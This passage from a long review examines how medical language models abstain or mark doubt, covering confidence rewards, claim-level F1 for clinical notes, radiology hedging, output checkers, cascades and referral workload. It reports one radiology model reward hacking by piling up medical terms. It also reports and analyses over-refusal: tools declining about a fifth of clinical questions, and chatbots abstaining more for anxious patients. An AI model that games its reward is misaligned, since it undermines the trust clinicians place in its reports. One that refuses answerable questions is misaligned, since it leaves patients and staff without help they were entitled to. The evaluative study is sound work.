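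*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran et al., 2026) raises a more basic objection, that a model's reported confidence may mostly measure how firmly it has settled on an answer. A model that has settled on andexanet alfa as the drug that reverses dabigatran could then report high confidence, even though that is the wrong drug. A threshold meant to catch doubtful answers would let this one through.

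Che and colleagues accept the objection as it applies to stated confidence. Their reward compares the confidence a model reports with whether its answer was right, so a model that often repeats the same wrong answers should learn to report lower confidence. That works only if something inside the model distinguishes these repeated errors from answers it repeats because it knows them. A developer could check this by collecting medical questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and comparing its confidence on those with its confidence on questions it always gets right.

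### Training for accuracy alone

Zhang and colleagues' method, TAPS, trains the model for accuracy and adds a threshold afterwards, without training the model to report its confidence. During training, "I don't know" is penalized as much as a wrong answer, so the reward does not push the model towards abstaining.

TAPS did better than two other abstention methods on the same general-knowledge questions as in the comparison with TruthRL. The share of its answers that were wrong was 8.1 points lower than for R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than for UCPO, which adjusts the training signal for abstentions as TIAR does. Most of the gain came from accuracy training, which lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons with the same kind of threshold applied to the untrained model.

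By design, TAPS produces a model that always answers, so safety depends entirely on the threshold applied outside the model. If a hospital connects the model to a second application without the estimator, that application will not withhold doubtful answers.

The reward also penalizes requests for missing information. If the training set included the enoxaparin question without the kidney result, the model would lose a point for asking for that result and earn one for stating the dose in the answer key. The estimator might then assign the dose high confidence and let it through, because the standard dose is well known. A developer who uses TAPS, or a confidence report with a correctness reward, would need to leave such questions out of accuracy training and separately teach the model to ask for missing facts, for example with rewards like those of *Abstain-R1*.

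## How can a model decline only part of a note, report or long answer?

Suppose the woman with the clot in her leg is ready to go home, and a model drafts her discharge summary from the ward's notes. The draft makes 20 claims, and 19 are right. The other is that she takes enoxaparin twice a day, although the ward cut it to once a day because of her kidneys. A model that can only give or decline the whole summary must either pass on a dangerous error or withhold 19 correct claims.

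The choice gets worse as the text gets longer. If a summary makes 20 claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, there is only a 54% chance that all of them are right. To be 90% sure of the whole summary, the model would have to be 99.5% sure of each claim. Radiology models in 2024 were far less accurate than that. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) report in *RadFlag* that even high-performing ones can invent findings in about 40% of their sentences. A model that declined every report containing an error would therefore rarely produce a report.

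With partial abstention, the model withholds a doubtful claim and gives the rest. It can do this in three ways:

- omit the claim: "Enoxaparin 60 mg for three months";
- mark it as uncertain: "Enoxaparin 60 mg, possibly twice a day (notes unclear)";
- leave a field for the clinician: "Enoxaparin 60 mg, how often: [to be confirmed]".

An omission gives the reader no sign that anything is in doubt. In a radiology report, it can even imply that a finding is absent, because radiologists usually list every abnormality and leave normal findings implied. If a model is unsure about a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and leaves it out, the reader will conclude that there isn't one.

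### From coverage to claim recall

For a long text, two measures replace coverage and conditional accuracy:

- claim precision = claims in the note that the source supports ÷ all claims in the note
- claim recall = source claims that the note contains ÷ all source claims that belong in it

Claim precision corresponds to conditional accuracy on an exam. False claims don't raise claim recall, so it corresponds to the share of all questions answered correctly rather than to coverage, which also counts wrong answers. On an exam, a model can make at most one error per question, but in a note it can keep inventing claims for as long as it writes.

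The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

### Training on claims

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, used F1 as the reward for a model that turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. They took 1,000 conversations with an 80/20 split between training and testing. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Training went through these steps:

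1. GPT-4o extracts the clinical claims from each conversation once, and the program stores them as reference claims.
2. The policy writes three notes for the same conversation.
3. GPT-4o extracts the claims from each note.
4. A claim checker called DocLens computes precision (does the conversation support each claim in the note?) and recall (does the note contain each reference claim?).
5. The reward is ten times the F1 score, and GRPO updates the policy.

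The method requires neither a human-written reference note nor a separately trained reward model. In a second version, any note with an F1 below 0.6 received zero reward. The researchers tested both versions on held-out conversations and on ACI-Bench, a collection they had not used in training.

| Test set | Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out conversations | Before training | 84.4% | 64.6% | 0.732 |
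| Held-out conversations | F1 reward, 3 epochs | 89.9% | 69.2% | 0.782 |
| Held-out conversations | F1 reward with cut-off, 2 epochs | 89.9% | 68.9% | 0.780 |
| ACI-Bench | Before training | 88.6% | 65.2% | 0.753 |
| ACI-Bench | F1 reward, 3 epochs | 90.8% | 69.7% | 0.788 |
| ACI-Bench | F1 reward with cut-off, 2 epochs | 89.6% | 69.6% | 0.782 |

On the held-out conversations, unsupported claims fell from about 16 to 10 per 100, and the notes became more complete. Improvement on both measures is encouraging because penalty training on exam questions had cut errors mainly by withholding answers. The trained model still left out 31% of the reference claims.

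The same checker supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the model could have raised its scores by exploiting the checker, as has happened with rubrics. GPT-5 provided a partly independent evaluation by comparing notes from before and after training. It rated the trained model's notes better for completeness and brevity and counted fewer hallucinations in them. According to the abstract, the trained model's notes were also preferred for factuality, but the detailed results show the two models almost equal on that measure.

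Training with the cut-off reached nearly the same scores in one fewer epoch (pass through the training data). The cut-off works by widening the gap between a bad note's reward and the group average. If three notes have F1 scores of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.75, the worst is 1.2 reward points below the average without the cut-off and 4.8 points below with it. But the cut-off also penalises caution. A note that contains fewer than 43% of the reference claims has an F1 score below 0.6 even if everything in it is true, so it earns the same reward as a note full of invented claims.

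### What F1 does with a doubtful claim

Suppose a conversation contains ten reference claims and the model has drafted a note with ten claims. Six of the drafted claims are certain, and the other four have a 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% chance of being true. The table shows the effect of adding those four one at a time, from most to least likely. The last three columns give the expected number of true claims minus λ times the expected number of false ones.

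| Claims in the note | Expected false claims | F1 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sure claims | 0 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Plus the 90% claim | 0.1 | 0.81 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Plus the 70% claim | 0.4 | 0.84 | 7.2 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Plus the 50% claim | 0.9 | 0.85 | 7.2 | 3.6 | −9.9 |
| Plus the 30% claim | 1.6 | 0.84 | 6.8 | 0.4 | −23.6 |

Under F1, the best note leaves out only the 30% claim. With a penalty of 5, it leaves out three of the four doubtful claims, and with a penalty of 20, all four.

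The reason is that F1 has an answering threshold of its own. If every true claim matches one reference claim, F1 equals 2T ÷ (n + R), where T is the number of true claims, n the number of claims in the note and R the number of reference claims. Adding a claim with probability q of being true changes the expected score to 2(T + q) ÷ (n + 1 + R). This is an improvement when

q > T ÷ (n + R),

which is half the F1 score the note already has. F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed 50%. At the 0.78 that Jhaveri and colleagues' model reached, a claim is worth including once it is 39% likely to be true. A penalty of λ per false claim sets the threshold at λ/(1 + λ) instead, as it does for single questions.

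F1 also weights every claim equally, so an invented dose lowers the score no more than a wrong start date for a cough. Jhaveri and colleagues note that developers could reweight the claims to suit a hospital's preferences. A higher penalty for false doses would be one such change, but they did not test it.

### Trading precision against recall in X-ray reports

A hospital screening for tuberculosis wants a report that misses little, while a surgeon confirming a diagnosis wants one that invents little. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, trained one model to do either. Their reward for clinical content is

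w × precision + (1 − w) × recall,

where w is a setting between 0 and 1. (The paper calls it λ, but it isn't a penalty for errors.) A program called CheXbert reads each report and fills in 14 labels, mostly chest findings, and the reward compares these with the labels from the radiologist's report. Similarity to the radiologist's wording makes up the remaining tenth of the reward. During training, w varied at random between examples, and the network received its value as an input. A user can then choose w for each report.

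The control worked on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. As w rose from 0 to 1, precision rose and recall fell. Penalties stated in prompts often failed, but this control likely worked partly because w changes which of the five candidate reports for an image scores best. GRPO's division by the spread of their scores therefore doesn't cancel the effect of w. The value of w also enters the network's layers directly, so the model doesn't have to learn what a sentence in the prompt means.

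F1 peaked at w = 0.3, with 50.5% precision and 65.6% recall. The best earlier system in the comparison had 54.9% precision and 46.8% recall. Much of the gain in F1 therefore came from reporting more findings, and about half of the model's positive labels had no match in the radiologist's report.

Another version, which used the clinical reward but did not compare the five candidates with each other, reached 59.0% precision and 33.0% recall. Per 100 findings in the radiologists' reports, the full method gives 33 more correct findings and 41 more false ones than this version. The full method is therefore better only if the penalty for a false finding is less than about 0.8 times the credit for a correct one.

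This control doesn't visibly teach partial abstention. The scoring counts an uncertain finding as present and an unmentioned one as absent, so "possible pneumonia" gets the same score as "pneumonia". In one example, the baseline model's report described the heart's size as "borderline", while the trained model's report described it as enlarged, which agreed with the radiologist. The reward can teach the model to report more or fewer findings, but it doesn't favor a hedge over a flat statement.

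#### A reward in three layers

HiMed-RL, the method that Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond N-grams*, adds a check on the report's meaning to rewards for its wording. It trains a three-billion-parameter model on three layers of reward:

- words: how many short word sequences the report shares with the radiologist's report;
- concepts: two further overlap measures, plus a bonus for each term from a medical vocabulary, up to a cap;
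- meaning: scores from a larger language model for accuracy, relevance and completeness.

The first two layers get most of the weight early in training, and the weight then shifts gradually to the third. On MIMIC-CXR, this schedule scored 0.544 on RaTEScore, a measure of agreement on medical terms, compared with 0.525 for fixed equal weights.

An early report described opacities throughout the lungs but also said that the lungs were clear, then diagnosed pneumonia and heart failure, neither of which fitted the radiologist's report. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model piled up medical terms to collect points. The third layer's bonus, as the researchers define it, rewards a term whether or not it applies to the patient. A model that leaves out a doubtful finding loses the bonus for naming it, so this layer discourages partial abstention. The accuracy score penalises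 inventions, but the completeness score penalises omissions, and no layer rewards saying that a finding is uncertain.

### Training a model to mark doubt

Radiologists' reports contain many hedges, such as "may represent" and "cannot exclude". *UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses these hedges as training examples. The model first learns to connect hedged phrases with regions of the X-ray through supervised fine-tuning. It then learns from about 2,000 worked examples to look at a region again when its reasoning becomes uncertain. Finally, training rewards the model when the region it revisits matches the text that follows better than random regions of the same size do.

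Copying hedges teaches the model where radiologists tend to be unsure, which may not be where the model is likely to be wrong. If the model misreads a clear image, the radiologist's report contains no hedge for it to copy. The reward doesn't correct this, because it covers format, accuracy, coherence and the choice of region, but not whether hedged claims are wrong more often than unhedged ones.

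Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, train the model to state its own confidence. Their method, ConRad, adds a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. If the sentence has a probability q of being supported by the radiologist's report and the model states confidence p, the average reward is proportional to

q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p).

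Like the Brier score, this is highest when p equals q. Training changes only how the model assigns the confidence score, so it doesn't reward the model for writing a worse report whose errors are easier to predict.

After training on 1,500 examples, the average gap between stated confidence and actual support fell from 0.44 to 0.24. The confidence score still separated supported from unsupported sentences only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.63, up from 0.56. The researchers then deleted sentences that scored below various cut-offs. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how many supported sentences were lost for each unsupported one removed.

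| Sentences kept | Number | Supported | Supported lost per unsupported removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42% | – |
| Confidence 6 or more | 4,634 | 47% | 0.39 |
| Confidence 8 or more | 2,106 | 56% | 0.54 |
| Confidence 10 | 53 | 64% | 0.72 |

The strictest cut-off is hardly better than deleting sentences at random, which would lose 0.73 supported sentences for each unsupported one removed. The cut-off also leaves almost nothing to read, and a third of what remains still lacks support. A score for the whole report, which counts both missing and false findings, fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore advise flagging doubtful sentences for a radiologist instead of deleting them.

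One version gave each report a single confidence score. When three raters judged 50 reports, the correlation between the model's confidence and their average rating was 0.27, up from 0.07 before training. That correlation is still too weak to decide which reports a radiologist can skip.

The five systems differ in what they learn to do with a doubtful claim:

| System | What training aims at | Learns to mark doubt? |
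|---|---|---|
| Jhaveri and colleagues | F1 of claims | No |
| Chen, Jin and colleagues | Precision and recall of findings, wording | No |
| HiMed-RL | Wording, medical terms, overall accuracy and completeness | No |
| UR2-MLLM | Radiologists' hedges, then accuracy and attention to the right region | Yes, by copying radiologists |
| ConRad | Confidence that matches support for each sentence | Yes, as a number |

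### Checking the finished text

A separate checker can also withhold text after the model has written it. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called MedVAL, which compares a text with its source material, lists the errors and assigns one of four risk levels. The two highest levels mean that the text is unsafe to use without a clinician's review.

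The training data came from GPT-4o, which wrote both clean texts and texts with errors of a chosen severity. The researchers kept the examples whose rated severity matched the intended one. They tested the trained model against 12 physicians, who graded 840 machine-written texts across six tasks, including radiology summaries, Spanish translations of hospital records and notes from consultations.

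| Checker | Unsafe texts caught | Safe texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before MedVAL training | 86% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, before | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, after | 79% | 91% |

For these two models, training mainly reduced false alarms. GPT-4o missed 21% of unsafe texts after training, up from 17%. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, caught 9% of unsafe texts before training and 92% afterwards, but it then passed only 56% of safe texts.

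Most of the test texts came from prompts that asked for errors, so unsafe texts were far more common than a hospital would want. If 50 of 1,000 notes were unsafe, the trained Qwen model would catch 42 of them but also stop 236 safe notes. About five in six warnings would be false, and clinicians might soon stop reading them. On MEDEC, a separate test of detecting errors in medical text, the trained GPT-4o was right 63% of the time.

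MedVAL has access to the source, so it can check for missing claims and misplaced certainty as well as fabricated claims. Physicians classed 46% of the errors in the test as fabricated claims and 14% as missing claims. But MedVAL can't detect errors already in the source. When the source is only a patient's question about a drug, it has to rely on medical knowledge from its training.

The study also casts doubt on rewards for similar wording. On 190 radiology summaries, the physicians' risk grades correlated at 0.83 with the trained checkers' grades but only 0.26 with ROUGE-L, one of the overlap measures that HiMed-RL rewards. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ROUGE-L, because it scores a summary against the radiologist's version, while the physicians checked it against the original findings. Still, a summary that shares most of its words with a good one can be dangerous if it leaves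 out a "no".

#### Comparing several drafts

Consistency checks need no source text. The model writes several reports for the same X-ray, and a program treats a claim as doubtful if it appears in only some of them. In *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used ten extra reports per image. For each sentence in the original report, they measured the average share of its medical terms missing from the extra reports.

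Rejecting the 20% of reports with the least agreement raised the average factual score of the remaining reports by about 10% for one model and 9% for another. Within a report, the most doubtful sentence was also the least accurate in 83% of cases. The least doubtful sentence was the most accurate in only 59%, because the model sometimes makes up the same claim in every draft.

The method was weakest on reports with a pneumothorax, where a mistake could be most urgent. Doubt and factual score had a correlation of −0.53 across all reports, but only −0.08 among these. The researchers suggest that the model had seen too few cases, since about 1% of its training examples showed a pneumothorax. The sentence check also ignores omissions, so if every draft misses the pneumothorax, the check finds no disagreement about it.

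RadFlag works in a similar way but uses GPT-4 to count how many extra reports support each sentence. Its developers set the cut-off on 300 reports so that it would rarely flag a true sentence. On the other 208, it flagged 28% of the invented sentences from one model and 24% from another, and about 72% of the sentences it flagged were invented. It did well on sentences about medical devices and bones, but for the lungs and heart it flagged roughly as many true sentences as invented ones.

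RadFlag can also reject a whole report if several of its sentences are flagged. For one model, it rejected 57 reports with an average of 4.2 invented sentences each and accepted 151 with an average of 1.9. The accepted reports therefore contained more than half of all the invented sentences.

### When leaving something out does harm

A reward that counts only false claims doesn't penalize omissions, but an omission can lead to the same error as an invented claim. If the discharge summary leaves out the change to once-daily enoxaparin, the family doctor may continue the usual twice-daily dose. None of these studies followed patients, so they can't show how often this happens.

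The programs that extract and compare claims also make mistakes. When clinicians checked GPT-4's verdicts on 547 sentences for RadFlag, they agreed with 84% of them. In Jhaveri and colleagues' training, an error in the stored reference claims recurs whenever the program uses that conversation. If GPT-4o left the dose change off the list, a note that omits it loses no points. A note that mentions it might even lose points, because the training algorithm compares the note's claims with the stored list, although the paper defines precision against the conversation itself. ConRad has a related weakness. A language model judges which sentences are supported, and ConRad's confidence scores are trained to predict that model's verdicts, including its mistakes.

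A better reward would penalize silently omitting a needed claim more than leaving a visible gap. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 5. Leaving a field for the clinician loses 0.2 points because it takes time to fill in, and silently omitting a claim that belonged in the note loses 2. The model should then state a claim when it is at least 80% likely to be true, omit it below 10%, and leave a field in between. In the ten-claim example, it would state the 90% claim and leave fields for the other three.

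None of the five systems was trained with this kind of reward. Such a reward would need a claim extractor that recognises "how often: [to be confirmed]" as a deliberate gap. An extractor that only collects claims would find none there and score the field as an omission.

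## What happens to patients and clinicians when a model declines?

When a model declines to state an enoxaparin dose, the junior doctor still has a patient who needs one. The model can request the kidney result, or the software can pass the question to another model or to the ward pharmacist. Requesting information helps when a fact about the patient is missing, and another model helps when it has knowledge that the first lacks. A pharmacist can deal with both problems and take responsibility for the answer, but has the least time to spare.

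### Asking for the missing fact

*MediQ* (2024) is a benchmark that tests how models ask for missing patient information. A model starts with the full case, with only the patient's age, gender and main complaint, or with only the multiple-choice question. If the prompt doesn't offer the option to ask, models always answer from what they have. In the basic interactive version, the prompt gives the model a choice at each turn between asking a question and making a decision. The benchmark counts the questions and scores the final answer, because the quality of a medical question is hard to grade directly.

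Yang and Wu report that directly prompting models to ask follow-up questions lowered diagnostic performance in *MediQ*. To ask well, a model has to identify the fact that would change its answer and recognise when it has enough information. A reward for explaining what is missing trains only the first skill.

The user also has to be able to answer the model's question, and a patient at home may never have heard of a creatinine test. If the model lacks medical knowledge, the user probably can't supply it, and the model should search a reference library instead. Yang and Wu cite one system, i-MedRAG, that writes its own follow-up queries and searches for several rounds before it answers.

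### Passing the question to another model

Mohamadi and colleagues pass declined questions down a line of models, which they call a cascade. They use the five mathematics models that they had trained with different penalties for wrong answers:

1. The model trained with a penalty of 10 gets the question first.
2. If it gives a readable answer, the program returns that answer and stops.
3. If not, the question goes to the model trained with a penalty of 5, and then to those trained with 2, 1 and 0.
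4. If all five abstain, the program returns "I don't know".

The most cautious model goes first because its answers are the most reliable. The table shows the results on 2,538 competition problems as the cascade grew longer. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of newly added answers that were right.

| Penalties of the models used | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average queries | Added answers that were right |
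|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1.00 | 96% |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 | 88% |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 1.46 | 83% |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 | 75% |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 | 32% |

The fifth and last model restores almost full coverage, but more than two thirds of the answers it adds are wrong. It makes 11.4 errors per 100 problems when used alone, compared with 6.9 for the four-model cascade. Adding it to the cascade raises errors to 10.0, which undoes about two thirds of the improvement, and gains 1.4 right answers per 100 problems. If a right answer is worth 1 point, adding the fifth model is worthwhile only when the penalty for an error is below about half a point.

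The earlier steps also achieve less than the table suggests. The model trained with a penalty of 1 gets 87.6% of problems right and 6.3% wrong by itself, with a single query. Putting three more cautious models in front of it adds 0.9 right answers and 0.6 wrong ones per 100 problems. The full cascade does take less computing time than majority voting, in which the unpenalised model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen. Voting over four attempts gets 90.2% right, about the same as the cascade, but uses two and a half times as many queries.

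Mohamadi and colleagues tested cascades only on mathematics and logic puzzles, but the results from their medical models give some idea of how the last step would perform on medical questions. On MedMCQA, the unpenalised model was right on only 38% of the questions that the penalty-1 model mostly declined. Handing those questions to the unpenalised model would add about five errors for every three right answers. Nearly half of all questions would be handed over, compared with one in twenty in mathematics.

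All the models in such a cascade come from the same starting model, so they probably share many knowledge gaps. A hospital would gain more by passing declined questions to a stronger model or to one with access to a drug reference. That model would also need to be able to decline. Otherwise, the question stops at whichever model is most likely to guess and never reaches a person.

### Passing the question to a clinician

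A clinician who receives only "I don't know" has to work through the case from the beginning. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that sends the clinician its reasoning along with the case. A 13-billion-parameter language model reads reports of lower-back MRI scans and decides whether each describes narrowing at a given level of the spine. It writes the best reason for the diagnosis, the best reason against it, a conclusion and a probability. A small classifier also estimates the probability from the model's internal activations. The system refers the cases whose probability is closest to 50%.

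In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds judged the 30 most uncertain cases, about 5% of the test set. Each participant answered first and saw the model's reasoning only if the model disagreed. All 20 became more accurate with this guidance. They also responded differently to right and wrong advice, which suggests that they weren't simply deferring to the model. But none of them specialised in spinal disorders, and an experienced radiologist might gain much less. Participants also got no help when they made the same mistake as the model.

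In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained a separate program to choose who should read a chest X-ray. It can accept the AI's reading, refer the case to a radiologist, or refer it and show the radiologist the AI's reading. On 324 images with 14 possible findings each, the resulting readings were right 97.5% of the time, and the program referred 38% of cases to a radiologist. Radiologists who always saw the AI's reading were right 92.3% of the time.

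Those figures are less informative about workload than they seem. A "case" here is one possible finding on one image, and a version of the program given only the name of the finding did just as well. Such a version refers the same findings on every X-ray, so a radiologist would still have to open every image. The researchers also used the pooled judgement of several radiologists, which no hospital has on call.

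#### A system that leaves all advice to a doctor

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested guardrailed AMIE, a chatbot that declines to give any individual advice, however confident it is. It asks a patient about their symptoms and history, then writes a clinical note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. A primary care physician edits the draft and decides whether to send it or speak to the patient. The physician doesn't have to be present during the chat.

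The chatbot's restraint comes from instructions and a checker, not from reward training. A second model screens each reply for individual advice and can have it rewritten up to three times before the patient sees it. In 60 scenarios played by actors, the chatbot followed the rule against individual advice in 90% of conversations. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants given the same rule followed it in 92%, and early-career physicians in 72%. The chatbot asked about more of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important than either group of clinicians did, but still covered only 64% of them.

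The overseeing physicians approved the chatbot's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93% of scenarios. Their edits improved the diagnosis in only 7% of scenarios and made it worse in 22%. Independent physicians approved of the overseeing physician's decision in just half of the cases. When they disapproved, it was most often because they thought the notes needed different edits. A referral therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer, especially when the reviewer begins with a fluent draft. But the clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates them.

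### How many referrals would a hospital have to handle?

Suppose staff send a model 1,000 questions a day, and a pharmacist or doctor spends five minutes on each one it declines. The daily staff time in hours is 1,000 × (1 − coverage) × 5 ÷ 60. The table shows this time at coverage levels from the medical exam experiments, along with the number of wrong answers each model would still give.

| Model and exam | Coverage | Referrals a day | Staff time | Wrong answers a day |
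|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a confidence cut-off, MedQA | 72% | 280 | 23 hours | about 10 |
| Qwen-3-4B, abstention reward 0.3, MedMCQA | 59% | 410 | 34 hours | about 100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, λ = 1, MedMCQA | 54% | 460 | 38 hours | about 220 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, λ = 2, MedMCQA | 21% | 790 | 66 hours | about 50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, λ = 5, MedMCQA | 7% | 930 | 77 hours | about 10 |

Answering all 1,000 questions without a model would take 83 hours. The most cautious small model saves only six hours, while GPT-4o saves 60 with about the same number of errors. The models were tested on different exams, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a hospital would save more time by using a better model than by adjusting the penalty for a weak one.

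Over-refusal causes some of this work. At a penalty of 1, roughly 170 of the 460 daily referrals are questions that the unpenalised model would have answered correctly, and staff spend 14 hours a day on them.

Each referral may also take longer than five minutes, since a model that abstains well refers the harder questions. In Vedadi and colleagues' study, reviewing the chatbot's work took about 60% as long as physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. At 15 minutes per referral, even GPT-4o's 280 referrals would take 70 hours. If the hospital doesn't have enough staff, questions wait, and reviewers may start approving drafts without reading them closely.

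### Refusals in a product that doctors use

UpToDate Expert AI is the question-answering tool of UpToDate, a medical reference that many doctors consult. In an opinion piece, *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer*, the psychiatrist Timothy Lesaca (2026) writes that the tool reportedly declined 19% of real clinical questions, far more than general-purpose models did. The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* also reports that it refused one in five.

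Both articles refer to a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the method. The researchers gave 100 questions based on doctors' real queries to UpToDate Expert AI, its rival OpenEvidence and three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Three physicians, who didn't know which system had written which reply, ranked the replies to each question for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. The general models ranked above the other two systems. Because the study used only 100 questions, UpToDate's true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%.

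These accounts don't show whether declining was associated with fewer errors. The Medical Republic mentions 52 flagged errors for OpenEvidence, but a tester would need UpToDate's error rate on the questions it answered, and what it would have said to the questions it declined. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives UpToDate's score on US licensing exam questions as 88.4%, slightly below OpenEvidence's 89.6% and well below Gemini's 97.4%. A plain accuracy score can't show this either, because it counts refusals as errors.

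The ranking of answers to real questions has a similar problem, because a refusal is incomplete by definition and so probably ranks low even when it is the safest reply. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and could not be reproduced, and OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

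A tool limited to a reference library may decline because the library has no relevant article, so a doctor can infer little from the refusal about whether the question is risky. The doctor may then put the same question to a general chatbot, which will usually answer it.

### Do some patients get fewer answers?

Patients may get different replies to the same question depending on how they ask it. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots what words such as "rare" and "common" mean as descriptions of medical risk. The researchers varied how severe the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious, and counted a reply as an abstention if it gave no number.

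Anxious wording multiplied the odds of abstention by 4.6, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.3. The calm and mild columns below are calculated from the published averages. The calculation assumes that half of each chatbot's 800 prompts used anxious wording and half described a severe condition, as the confidence intervals imply.

| Chatbot (March 2025) | Calm | Anxious | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
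| ChatGPT-4o | 89% | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 94% | 91% | 95% |
| Grok 2.0 | 61% | 91% | 66% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 43% | 23% | 39% |

Some of these abstentions did not hurt the patient. When the researchers required a number, the chatbots' average estimate for "rare" was about 4%. European guidance on drug labels uses the word for risks of 0.01 to 0.1%, so an answer of 4% could badly frighten someone who is already worried. But the chatbots could have given a good answer by quoting the guidance to all patients, whether anxious or calm.

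All four chatbots are old by now, and the study doesn't show why they behaved this way. A ternary reward could also produce uneven abstention, even if it worked as intended. With a penalty of 5, a model should answer only if it is more than 83% likely to be right. Suppose it is right 90% of the time when patients describe a drug problem in standard English, but only 80% of the time when they write in a second language or use a local brand name. The best policy is then to answer the first group and decline the second. That protects the second group from errors, but gives the least help to people who may already find it hardest to get care.

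Training could also teach the model to respond to the wrong feature of a message. If anxious messages in the training data more often left out important facts, the model might learn to decline whenever someone sounds anxious. Testing on exam questions is unlikely to reveal this, because they are rarely worded the way a worried patient would write.

A developer could test for it by writing each question in a calm and an anxious version with identical facts, comparing how often the model abstains on each, and then making it answer both. If the model is equally accurate on both but declines the anxious one more often, the wording alone is causing over-refusal. If it is less accurate on the anxious version, the extra abstentions may be justified, and the developer should improve the answers instead of lowering the threshold. Neither Mohamadi and colleagues nor Jha and colleagues ran this test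 on their medical models.

### When declining prevents harm and when it causes it

Lesaca argues that a refusal can be what a patient needs when the question leaves out a decisive fact. He wants evaluators to check whether the tool identified the missing fact and directed the person somewhere safe.

The second of those checks determines whether declining does any good. Suppose a model declines 200 questions and would have got 30% of them, or 60, wrong. If all 200 go to a pharmacist who is wrong 5% of the time, there are 10 errors. If patients instead turn to websites and other chatbots that are wrong 40% of the time, there are 80, more than if the model had answered. A count of wrong answers will also leave out people who ask nobody, who may skip a dose they needed or stay at home with appendicitis.

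Anxious people may be especially exposed to this risk. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker point out that anxious people are more likely to look for health information online, so the patients whom a chatbot most often declines to answer may also be the most likely to try a worse source. They are more likely to take a safer next step if the chatbot tells them whom to contact and how soon than if it only says "I can't help with that."

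None of these studies measured whether patients fared better or worse when a model declined. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) came closest to ordinary care. In that study, 100 patients chatted with a version of AMIE before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the patients' records and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

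But the study had no control group, and it used the records to check diagnoses, not to compare patients' health. AMIE also told patients which diagnoses were possible, so the study did not test declining. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, where a poor answer or a refusal could do particular harm.

MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improve patient outcomes. A trial of abstention would have to randomly assign patients to a model that declines or one that answers, then follow everyone whose question went unanswered, including those who never asked anyone else.
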